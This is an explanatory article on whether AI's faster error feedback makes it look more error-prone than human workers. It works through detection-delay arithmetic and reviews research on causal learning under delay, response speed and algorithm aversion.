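# Does instant feedback make AI look more error-prone than human workers?

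## How an error rate can be misjudged

An error rate is the share of a person's or machine's outputs that are wrong. Employers, hospitals and regulators compare error rates when they decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system should do work that people do now, but they can only count the errors that somebody has noticed. People often notice AI errors quickly. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may see within seconds that a date in the answer is wrong, while a bookkeeper who enters an invoice under the wrong account may hear about it at the year-end audit, or never. If people judge by the mistakes they have come across so far, they will count the chatbot's error immediately but leave out the bookkeeper's until someone finds it. The claim examined here is that this difference in timing makes AI look more error-prone, compared with human workers, than it is.

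Complaints that people judge AI more harshly than human workers are common in business writing. In *Why do we expect our AI products to be flawless?*, the makers of Fin, an AI agent that answers customer-support requests, write that many customers hold it to a much higher standard than their own staff. Customers call Fin slow when it takes about 90 seconds to issue a refund, a job that can take a person up to a day. When Fin gets an answer wrong, they conclude that the technology is not ready, although "their human team makes way more mistakes all the time". This is a vendor's view, and the essay gives no error counts for Fin or for anybody's staff. It attributes the harshness to psychology and does not mention when the mistakes come to light. Entrepreneur's opinion piece *Why AI doesn't create bad decisions, it just exposes them faster* comes closer to discussing timing. It says that a weak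 decision used to take weeks to surface, but with AI the consequences arrive almost at once.

Researchers have reported that people both overestimate and underestimate machines' error rates. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) cites earlier work in which people overestimated a machine's error rate even when the machine was wrong only occasionally. But UC Irvine (2025) announced a study by its scientists in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The newsletter Product Picnic's *AI can make mistakes* argues that people forgive chatbots for confident errors that would ruin a human colleague's reputation.

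### The terms

The true error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone finds out. The observed error rate is the share of outputs that somebody has found to be wrong by a given date. The two differ because of detection delay, the time between the delivery of a wrong output and the discovery that it is wrong. Some errors are never discovered. Error salience is how easily people notice and remember an error. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was referring to salience when he said that AI models probably hallucinate (state falsehoods with confidence) less than people do, but "in more surprising ways" (*Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, Business Today, 2025).

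Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even though the algorithm is at least as accurate, especially after seeing it err. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people do this even when they know the algorithm is more accurate and lose money by ignoring it. Automation bias is the opposite failing, in which people accept an automated system's output without checking it enough and so miss its errors.

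Writers use both terms loosely. The Fin essay uses "automation bias" to mean excessive scrutiny of machines, the reverse of the standard sense. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave members of the public and West Point cadets an aircraft-identification task with a decision aid. It counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion and reported rates of 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These figures alone cannot show a prejudice against machines, because people also reject correct advice from one another.

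### The arithmetic of late discovery

One line of arithmetic connects the true rate to the observed one:

observed error rate at time *t* = true error rate × share of errors discovered by time *t*

Suppose an AI system makes errors in 4% of its outputs and a worker in 6% (the numbers are invented). Colleagues and customers catch most of the AI's errors early and most of the worker's late.

| | True error rate | Errors found within a month | Observed rate after a month | Errors found within a year | Observed rate after a year |
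|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 4% | 70% | 2.8% | 75% | 3.0% |
| Worker | 6% | 20% | 1.2% | 80% | 4.8% |

After a month, the AI looks more than twice as error-prone as the worker. After a year, though the work itself is the same, the worker looks 1.6 times as error-prone as the AI, close to the true ratio of 1.5.

The worker's true error rate is 1.5 times the AI's, so the AI looks worse as long as the share of its errors that people have discovered is more than 1.5 times the share discovered of the worker's. After a month, the AI's share is 3.5 times the worker's (70% against 20%). After a year, it is slightly smaller than the worker's. The ranking flips when people have caught a little under half of the worker's errors. A difference in timing can therefore easily hide a small difference in accuracy, but hiding a large one is harder. If the worker erred in 20% of cases instead of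 6%, the worker would look worse even after the first month.

A manager who knew what share of errors had been discovered could divide the observed error rate by that share to get the true rate. The worker's observed rate of 1.2% after a month, divided by 0.20, gives 6%. Ordinary records don't contain this share because it depends on errors nobody has found yet. To estimate it, someone has to check a random sample of old outputs thoroughly and see what fraction of the errors had already been found. It is easier to wait and count the errors found within a follow-up window, a set period after delivery that is the same for the AI and the worker. But a longer window only adds errors that eventually surface. In the example, a quarter of the AI's errors and a fifth of the worker's are still hidden after a year. If those fractions had been far apart, the observed rates would still have been misleading.

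The same formula can also make the AI look less error-prone than it is. Suppose the AI makes errors in 6% of its outputs and 10% of those errors are discovered, while the worker makes errors in 4% and 50% are discovered. The observed rates are 0.6% and 2.0%, so the worker, who makes a third fewer errors, looks more than three times as error-prone. Such a gap in discovery is plausible. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to spot mistakes, and that the truth about financial, dietary or career advice may come late. The everyday version of the claim overlooks these obstacles. A chatbot answers within seconds, but how soon anyone discovers that the answer is wrong depends on the subject and the reader.

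An apparent error rate also depends on how the work is checked. Institutions have spent centuries building checks against the mistakes people typically make. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* mentions casinos that rotate their dealers, surgical teams that count their instruments, copy-editing and double-entry bookkeeping. Such checks may miss the less familiar errors that AI makes. They may also catch a worker's error before delivery, in which case nobody counts it and the worker gets credit for accuracy that the checks helped produce.

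The share of errors discovered also changes as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research in which the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose the AI in the first example halves its true error rate from 4% to 2%, and its bored checkers now catch 35% of the errors within a month instead of 70%. The observed rate drops from 2.8% to 0.7%, so the AI appears to make a quarter as many errors as before when it actually makes half as many.

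### Counting errors instead of rates

All of this assumes that people think in rates, but they may count errors instead. If the AI in the first example produces 500 outputs a day and the worker produces 20, then at the first month's observed rates, each day's work yields 14 noticed errors from the AI and 0.24 from the worker, or about one every four days. By that count the AI looks 58 times as bad. This factor is the product of 25 for the AI's greater volume, 3.5 for the earlier discovery of its errors, and two-thirds for its lower true error rate.

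After a year, each day's work has led to 15 noticed errors for the AI and 0.96 for the worker. Someone who compares these counts will still rank the AI far below the worker, although comparing error rates would now rank them correctly. A fair count would compare the AI with the 25 workers whose output it matches. For each day's work, those workers would have 6 noticed errors after the first month and 24 after a year, compared with the AI's 14 and 15.

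Psychologists know of two habits of mind that could lead people to misjudge an error rate. One is the availability heuristic, judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 names of very famous women and 20 of less famous men; in others the sexes were reversed. Listeners asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names because those names were easier to remember.

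An error that somebody caught on the spot, or laughed about with colleagues, is plausibly easy to recall, like a famous name, and so seems more common than it is. This is an analogy, though, and it may not hold for people who see many outputs. According to the same paper, people judge relative frequencies quite accurately in long experiments where they watch events repeat many times. An employee who reads hundreds of an AI system's outputs every week may therefore have a better sense of its error rate than a customer who remembers one absurd reply.

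The other habit is denominator neglect, which means focusing on the number of cases and paying too little attention to the total they come from. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance. The effect was similar but weaker when a red bean meant losing a dollar, which is more like an error at work.

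The size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007) report in *Innumeracy and incentives* that 40% of the 1994 participants chose the 7-in-100 bowl, and 61% chose a bowl with 9 in 100. They ran 300 rounds of a similar game on a computer and added a control that the earlier studies lacked, rounds in which the larger urn offered the better odds. Players chose correctly 59.0% of the time when the small urn was better and 75.5% when the large one was. So the bias is real, but people also err about a quarter of the time when it favours the correct choice, and the earlier studies may have counted carelessness as bias. The bias also weakened over the course of the game.

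Research on health risks is closer to the problem of counting errors. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes an experiment, published by Yamagishi in 1997, in which participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice the first. In *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision*, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026) gave people in Japan current infection statistics. Most had overestimated their risk, and the statistics lowered the estimates when given as percentages but not as raw counts. A company that circulates a weekly list of its AI system's mistakes, without the number of tasks the system completed, is using the less helpful form.

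### Active and latent errors

Long before chatbots, the psychologist James Reason distinguished active errors, whose effects people feel almost immediately, from latent errors, which can lie dormant for years. A nurse who programs an infusion pump wrongly commits an active error. The latent error behind it might be the hospital's use of several different types of pump, which makes such mistakes more likely, according to *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *Active Error (or Active Failure)* adds that people notice active errors first because the person closest to the patient commits them.

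The errors people notice first can mislead them about where errors come from. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) cites an industry analysis that found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events at nuclear power plants. Control room operators had initiated only about 8% of those causes. Most of the rest came from maintenance work and managers' decisions. Reason also observes that feedback about production is quick and unambiguous, while feedback about safety is intermittent and often deceptive until there is a major accident. A manager can therefore see the money a bad decision saves before seeing its effect on safety.

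Humans and AI systems can both make active and latent errors. The active errors Reason describes are the slips of pilots, nurses and train drivers, and an AI system can write software whose flaw stays harmless until an unusual input arrives two years later. Whether an error is active or latent depends on the task and on the position of whoever does it. The formula leaves out the trigger that a latent error often needs before it does any damage, such as a technical fault or somebody else's slip. A year without bad news may therefore mean that the trigger has not occurred.

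### Separating timing from its rivals

If a company's staff wrongly believe that its AI system has a higher error rate than its human workers, there are three possible explanations. They may discover the AI's errors sooner, they may see more of them because the AI does more work, or they may judge the same error more harshly when the AI makes it. Only the first involves timing, and it can be addressed by tracking errors in both kinds of work over the same follow-up period. Comparing errors per output adjusts for differences in volume, and hiding who did the work from the people judging it addresses harsher judgment.

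Much of the evidence cited for the timing claim is about harsher judgment of AI. The best-known example is Dietvorst's finding, summarized in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), that decision makers avoided algorithms after seeing them err, even though the algorithms outperformed people. The same paper notes that Logg and colleagues found conditions under which people prefer the algorithm. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Rogelberg (2026) reported research in which staff were more likely to blame AI "employees" for workplace mistakes. But blame is not an estimate of how often AI errs, since someone can blame the software for a serious mistake and still know that it is usually right.

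Ordinary experience cannot settle whether instant feedback makes AI look more error-prone, because people mostly get quick feedback on AI work and slow feedback on human work. An experiment would also need to test slow feedback on AI work and quick feedback on human work. Every participant would judge the same 100 outputs in the same order. The experimenters would tell a random half that an AI system produced the outputs and the other half that a person did. Within each half, some participants would learn immediately whether each output was right, and the others would learn a week later. Everyone would then estimate how many of the 100 were wrong and say whom they would trust with the next 100.

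Suppose the true error rate is 10%, and the average estimates are 14% for the AI with immediate feedback, 11% for the AI with delayed feedback, 12% for the person with immediate feedback and 9% for the person with delayed feedback. In everyday life, people would compare the AI with immediate feedback to the person with delayed feedback, a gap of five percentage points. Three of those points come from timing (14 minus 11) and two from the label (11 minus 9). Immediate feedback also raises the estimate for the person by three points, so timing has the same effect on both. If the estimate for the person with immediate feedback were 10% instead of 12%, immediate feedback would add three points for the AI and only one for the person, and timing would raise estimates mainly by giving people a reason to judge the AI harshly.

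The date of the question matters as much as the division into four groups. Participants still waiting for the late feedback have seen no confirmed errors, so a low estimate from them would show only that they make too little allowance for what they have yet to learn. Asking after the week is up is a more demanding test, because all four groups have then received identical information. If estimates then differed between quick and slow feedback, it would mean that timing changes how people remember or weigh errors.

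Some recent experiments contain parts of this design. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes a randomised labelling experiment on why experts miss AI's errors, which offers a model for varying the source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compares chatbot users who learn the correct answers with users who do not, but this tests withheld feedback rather than delayed feedback. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied delay in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Their 26 participants commanded five aircraft in a naval battle game, took advice from one AI on attack and another on defence, and saw the results of their decisions only after a series of moves. After a bad game, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. This suggests that delay may misdirect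 blame as well as postpone it, but the experiment had no human adviser or immediate-feedback group for comparison.

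## Experiments on delayed feedback and answer speed

### Delay and judgments of cause

Psychologists studied how delay affects people's judgments of cause and effect long before chatbots existed. In a 1989 experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson, people pressed a key and watched for a triangle to light up on a computer screen. When the link was strong, about three in four presses lit the triangle, after a delay of 0 to 16 seconds. Participants then rated how strongly pressing the key caused the triangle to light up. Their ratings fell as the delay grew, even though the key worked just as reliably.

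Later papers differ slightly on the limit. In *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, Buehner and May (2003) report that people failed to identify the causal link once the delay exceeded two seconds. In *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, Zhang and Rottman (2023) say that ratings fell when the delay was longer than four seconds. In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, Greville and Buehner describe judgments that drop quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay increases.

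The original explanation was that people link two events less strongly the further apart in time they occur. Buehner and May argued instead that a delay weakens this link mainly when people expect an immediate result, and in *Abolishing the effect of reinforcement delay on human causal learning* (2004) they reported eliminating the effect. Buehner and McGregor reversed it in 2006. According to Zhang and Rottman, people who expected a long delay saw a stronger causal link when the delay was long than when it was short.

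Expectations matter because people have to work out which press goes with which flash. Someone who expects an instant response sees a press followed by nothing, then a few seconds later a flash with no apparent cause, and both suggest that the key does very little. People can pair the press and flash correctly if they know that the flash comes five seconds late.

A manager faces a similar problem when an error surfaces late. If a customer complains in November about an order that went wrong in March, the cause could be the clerk who entered it, the warehouse, a price change in June or the customer. Until the complaint, the months of silence seemed to show that the clerk's work was fine. Even after the error is found, it doesn't count against whoever made it unless someone traces it to them.

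In the earlier example, an AI system errs in 4% of its outputs and a worker in 6%. Three-quarters of the worker's errors that came to light within a year did so after the first month. If colleagues trace only half of those later discoveries to the worker, the worker's observed error rate for the year falls from 4.8% to 3.0%. The same lapse lowers the AI's rate only from 3.0% to 2.9%, because most of its known errors surfaced early. Even after a year, the two observed rates would be nearly equal, although the worker makes 50% more errors than the AI. Good records prevent this, because if every ledger entry carries the initials of the person who made it, nobody has to infer the cause of a mistake found late.

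### From seconds to months

Zhang and Rottman tested delays thousands of times longer than those in the key-press experiments. For 16 days, 200 people used a phone app that told them each day whether they had taken an imaginary medicine. After a delay of about 0, 3, 9 or 21 hours, depending on their group, the app told them whether they had been in pain. For some participants, the medicine made pain more likely. They had pain on six of the eight days with the medicine and two of the eight days without it. For the others, it made pain less likely by the same amount.

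The delay slowed learning. In the second half of the experiment, the predictions of people with longer delays reflected the medicine's effect less strongly. By the end they had mostly caught up, and the groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of the medicine's effect, their forecasts for the next day or their willingness to keep taking it.

For one of the final questions, participants recalled on how many days they had seen each combination of medicine and pain, which is similar to estimating an error rate. Longer delays may have slightly weakened the pattern in these recollections, but the evidence is thin because only one of the two statistical tests was significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.085). So waiting most of a day caused no clear lasting harm, even to people's memory of how often things happened.

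But the app made learning easier than it usually is at work. Participants had only one possible cause to consider, received the result at a set time, and wrote a short story about each event, which may have helped them remember it. Zhang and Rottman warn that a delay could be more harmful if other possible causes occurred during it. They also cite experiments with delays of seconds, in which people gave lower causal ratings when the length of the delay varied. Errors at work tend to surface at unpredictable times, often after several people have handled the same job.

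The delays in these experiments, measured in seconds, can't be applied directly to work. Zhang and Rottman mention a proposal from research on animal learning that a longer delay does no harm if the time between outcomes grows in proportion. On that view, two weeks is a long wait for someone who answers 50 emails a day but a short one for someone who completes two audits a year. The finding more likely to apply at work is that late feedback misleads people most when they weren't expecting it and a lot has happened in the meantime. Even then, these experiments measured whether people saw a link between an action and its result, and someone can know that a colleague causes errors but still misjudge how many.

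### How often feedback comes

How soon feedback comes is separate from how often it comes. An investor can check a share price every hour or once a year, and the price is up to date either way. Frequent checking can lead investors to what economists call myopic loss aversion. They turn down a risk that is worth taking in the long run because they look at results over short periods, in which losses are common, and they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

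Suppose a coin toss wins $20 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and a person feels losses 2.5 times as strongly as gains. One toss has a felt value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 × 2.5, or −2.5, so the person refuses. Two tosses judged together win $40 a quarter of the time, win $10 half the time and lose $20 a quarter of the time. Their felt value is 10 + 5 − 12.5, or +2.5, so the person accepts. Judging the two tosses together lowers the chance of seeing a loss from a half to a quarter.

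In 1997 Gneezy and Potters tested this idea by letting people bet on a lottery that made bettors money on average. One group chose a bet and saw the result in every round. The other group set their bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result, and they bet more. But this second group had fewer chances to change their bets as well as less frequent feedback.

*Psychological and environmental determinants of myopic loss aversion* describes an experiment that added a group who saw every result but could change their investments only every three rounds. Myopic loss aversion didn't appear in all participants and was most likely among those who lost money in the early rounds or had little confidence in their ability to invest. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reported two studies that varied the frequency of feedback and of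 decisions separately, with much greater statistical power than earlier studies. Frequent decisions made people avoid risk, but frequent feedback did not.

If the same holds for AI tools, seeing every mistake matters less than being free to react to each one. A chatbot's user can go back to doing the job by hand after any bad answer. A manager can't replace a colleague every day, so the colleague's good and bad days have time to average out before the manager makes a decision. Showing the manager the colleague's errors sooner and more often wouldn't remove that difference.

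A tool that saves 10 minutes when it is right, wastes 40 minutes when it is wrong, and is right 90% of the time would save an average of five minutes per answer. A user who decides after each answer whether to keep using it would have just lost time in about one in ten of those decisions. Over 100 answers, the tool would save more than eight hours on average, and if its errors are independent, the chance of an overall loss is below one in a thousand. The user could therefore commit in advance to trying the tool for 100 answers, then decide based on the total time saved or lost. This would be especially useful if the first few answers were bad, since early losses made investors more cautious.

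All of these investment experiments measured people's willingness to take a risk, not how often people thought they had lost. Myopic loss aversion could therefore explain why someone gives up on an AI tool too soon, even if they know exactly how often it errs.

### How quickly the answer arrives

Answer speed is different from feedback speed. Until people find out whether an answer was right, they may treat its speed as a clue to its accuracy.

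*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In the early studies, people imagined working in a university or company and consulting either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. They read that each prediction had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was. The later studies tested only the algorithm.

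| Study | What was predicted | Participants | Slow prediction from a person | Slow prediction from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students' success | 304 | Seemed more accurate | Seemed less accurate |
| 2 | Product sales | 302 | Seemed more accurate | Seemed less accurate |
| 3 | Product sales | 486 | Seemed more accurate | Seemed less accurate |
| 4a and 4b | Students' success; employees' absences | 100 in each | Seemed more accurate | No significant difference |
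| 5 | Football results | 236 | Not tested | Seemed worse |
| 6 | Product sales | 200 | Not tested | Made people likelier to ask a colleague instead |
| 7 | Football results, for a cash bonus | 200 | Not tested | Seemed worse, and people chose it less often |

Response speed affected ratings of human predictions much more than ratings of algorithmic ones. In study 3, participants rated the accuracy of a slow human prediction 4.85 out of 7 and a quick one 3.34. For the algorithm, they rated a slow prediction 4.69 and a quick one 4.91. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but effort raised their opinion only of the human's prediction. About 81% considered forecasting sales difficult for a person, while 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. When studies 4a and 4b described some of the predictions as very difficult because only one or two pieces of information were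 available, people rated slow predictions above quick ones overall.

The advantage of quick predictions grew as participants gained experience with the algorithm. In study 5, each participant saw 12 football predictions from a real forecasting algorithm, either all described as quick or all described as slow. The quick ones scored 0.44 points higher on the first prediction and 0.78 higher on the last. In study 7, participants saw response times of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds and picked three predictions that would earn them money if correct. They chose quick ones 63.5% of the time. Americans, who knew less about the English league in question, favoured quick predictions more than the British did (67.6% against 59.3%), perhaps because they had less other information to judge by.

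These results give little support to the idea that speed makes AI look error-prone. In ordinary life, people mostly compare quick answers from machines with slow answers from people, and in study 3 these scored almost the same (4.91 and 4.85). The algorithm scored much higher than people only when both answered quickly, and slightly lower when both were slow. Rushing human workers to match the AI's speed in a test could therefore make their work look worse to a judge who knows how long it took.

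The findings for algorithms are also fragile. The effect in studies 4a and 4b was too small to be statistically significant. In a supplementary study that described the source as having average expertise, people thought slow predictions were more accurate whether they came from a person or an algorithm. No participant in the seven studies learned during the task whether a prediction was right.

### Answer speed and chatbots

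Research on conversation with machines has mostly found that waiting does harm. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) made people wait between 1 and 20 seconds for a task partner to act, and longer waits reduced trust and reliance. They found the same with a physical robot. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), slow replies made on-screen characters seem less competent and left people less willing to talk to them again.

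People can rate a text chatbot's replies lower when they arrive very quickly. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the replies less useful than the 9-second group did. Ratings of trust in the information, which are closer to a judgment about errors, did not differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

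The largest effect comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) took advantage of the site's practice of reusing stored answers to save money. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly showed visitors either a new answer as the model wrote it or a stored one. Stored answers typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

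The researchers could compare votes on 265 texts that unfolded gradually for some visitors and appeared at once for others. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when visitors watched them unfold and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters could also add labels to explain their choice. Compared with the rival answer, they were 7 percentage points more likely to label the same text incorrect when it had appeared at once, so speed made these AI answers look wrong more often even though the words had not changed.

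There are reasons to be cautious about the 7 points. The labels were optional, and voters may have chosen them to justify a preference they already had. The questions were repetitive, and one accounted for 19% of the answers analyzed. The stored answer also usually appeared next to one that was still being written, which may have made it seem less valuable. This contrast cannot be the whole explanation, because stored answers received fewer thumbs-up even when both answers on the screen were stored, though the drop was smaller.

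Watching the text appear seems to have helped more than the wait itself. In 324,029 other conversations on the site, where visitors watched both answers being written, Chen and colleagues found no detectable benefit from taking longer. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the chance of winning for each doubling of the time. Chatbots normally show their text as they write it, so most users rarely see the kind of answer that voters penalised.

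Task difficulty may explain why slowness hurt StatCast but slightly helped GPT-4o. People expect a statistical program to produce a forecast easily, whereas good advice or writing seems to need thought. This guess fits the results of Efendić and colleagues, but nobody tested it on chatbots in these experiments. The chatbot experiments also had no human author for comparison, so they can't show whether the same speed would count against a person.

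### The missing direct test

A limited search found no experiment like the one outlined earlier, which would vary both the feedback delay and the supposed source of the work. The search may have missed one.

Several experiments come close to testing whether instant feedback makes AI look more error-prone than human workers. In the naval game described earlier, Parakh and Feigh gave every player late feedback and only AI advisers, so they did not vary the delay or compare AI with human advisers.

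*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes an experiment in which two groups received identical advice. One group saw an icon of a person beside the advice, and the other saw an icon of a computer. Both groups read that the source was 80% accurate. Participants never found out during the experiment which advice was wrong, so feedback did not affect their opinion of either source.

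In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people received feedback after each task, but only on an AI adviser's predictions. An exploratory analysis found that they relied on the AI less after its advice had made their own answer worse. Over the whole series of tasks, however, feedback tended to increase their trust. Quick feedback reveals an AI's correct answers as well as its mistakes, so it can improve the AI's reputation if the AI is right more often than people expected.

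## The forecasting experiments that named algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a human. Seeing feedback on the model's performance made people less willing to bet on it, even though it forecast better than the human and most of those who could compare the two had seen it do so.

In Study 1, participants played MBA admissions officers. They read facts from the applications of real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. The model made its predictions from the same facts.

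The experimenters randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the student's true ranking after each. Another group made no forecasts but saw 15 of the model's, each followed by the true ranking. A third group made forecasts and saw the model's prediction next to their own and the true ranking. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true ranking earned a dollar.

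| Study | Participants | Task | Human forecaster | Main difference from Study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students | The participant | |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students | The participant | Everyone saw both forecasters, under one of three payment rules |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | The participant | The model had a much bigger lead |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | The participant | Larger repeat of Study 3a |
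| 4 | 354 | MBA students | Someone from Study 1 | Participants bet on the model or a stranger |

In the airline task, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by how many air passengers departed from them in 2011. They used five facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports. They had ten practice rounds and then placed their bet on a single forecast.

The human forecasters' error was 15–29% higher than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% higher on the airline task. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both perform, and 610 of them saw the model make the smaller average error.

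### What people chose and what they believed

*An example data analysis* re-analyzes the raw data from Study 1 and shows how many people in each group bet on the model. The table combines those counts with average ratings and estimates from the original paper. A "hit" is a forecast within five percentiles of the true percentile.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model (1–5) | Confidence in themselves (1–5) | Estimated hits by the model | Estimated hits by themselves |
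|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |

About two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with a quarter of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people more likely to choose the model. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who saw only the model's results. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who saw only their own results, a difference that was not statistically significant.

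Participants may have been lenient partly because they were judging themselves. In Study 4, the human forecaster was a stranger, and seeing the stranger's results significantly lowered confidence in that person, from 3.11 to 2.79. Confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86. These two drops were more similar in size than when participants judged their own forecasts, and a stranger is a closer match for the human worker whom an employer compares with an AI system.

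Participants who bet on their own forecasts usually earned less than they would have by betting on the model's. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38. Each of the ten forecasts was worth a dollar, so the model's hit rate was about 18% and the participants' about 14%.

Every group therefore overestimated the model's accuracy, including the groups that mostly refused to bet on it. Watching the model perform made people's estimates more accurate. Those who saw both forecasters estimated that the model was five percentage points ahead on average, close to its real lead of four, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Their refusal to use the model did not come from overestimating how often it missed.

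The airline task offers some evidence that people exaggerated the model's errors. In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters estimated that the model was off by an average of 6.5 places, when it had been off by 4.4. They estimated their own average error correctly, at 8.3 places. The answers varied widely, so a few very high guesses may have raised the average estimate for the model. On average, people still recognised that the model made smaller errors than they did.

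Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would bet on it. A company that wants to know whether its staff overestimate an AI system's error rate should therefore ask them to estimate it, rather than judge by their willingness to use the system.

### Equal timing and unequal visibility

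Dietvorst and colleagues gave feedback immediately after each practice forecast, whether it came from the model or a human. The experiments therefore show how differently people react to model and human errors that they see equally soon, but they did not test whether people would have judged the model more harshly if the human's results had arrived a month later.

The experiments do help show what happens when people see only one forecaster's mistakes. Participants who saw only the model's results were like someone who has seen an AI system's early errors but not yet a colleague's later ones. In Study 1, they estimated a hit rate of 28% for the model and 33% for themselves, wrongly ranking themselves above the model. Participants who saw both sets of results correctly ranked the model higher.

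The same thing happened in Study 4. People who saw only the model's results estimated 38% for the model and 41% for the stranger, while people who saw both estimated 43% and 40%. The gaps are small, and the paper reports no test of whether these reversals could be due to chance.

No such reversal occurred in the airline task. In Study 3b, people who had seen only the model's results still expected it to rank 15 of the 50 states exactly right, compared with 9 for themselves. The model had a much bigger lead in this task, so the result matches the earlier arithmetic, in which uneven discovery of errors easily hides a small difference in accuracy but not a large one.

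These comparisons give some support to the idea that seeing AI's mistakes first makes AI look worse than people. But people in these groups never saw the human results, and nobody tested what happens when those results arrive late. In Study 1, showing people both sets of results corrected the average ranking but didn't make them any more willing to choose the model. If the same holds at work, making human mistakes more visible might correct people's estimates but leave them reluctant to use AI.

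### The expectation of near-perfect machines

One popular explanation for the harsher reaction is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, an expectation psychologists call the perfect automation schema. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues argued that people notice and remember an automated aid's errors because they violate this expectation. People know that humans make mistakes, so a human error is less surprising. On this account, machine errors stand out more even when they are no more frequent or serious.

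Participants in Study 3b had very high expectations of the model. The control group, who hadn't seen either forecaster, thought it would rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6.0. They also expected to rank 16.7 states exactly right themselves, and people got only 2.2. In proportion, they overestimated themselves even more than they overestimated the model.

Seeing results lowered participants' expectations of both the model and themselves by about half. People who saw only the model's forecasts expected it to get 15.2 states right, and people who saw only their own expected to get 8.4 right. By this measure, participants learned as much from their own errors as from the model's.

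Other answers also fit the explanation poorly. In Study 3a, people who had watched only the model rated its performance against their expectations at 2.99 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), so on average they were not disappointed. The hope of getting a perfect prediction from a human doesn't explain the choices either, because every group thought the model was more likely to make one.

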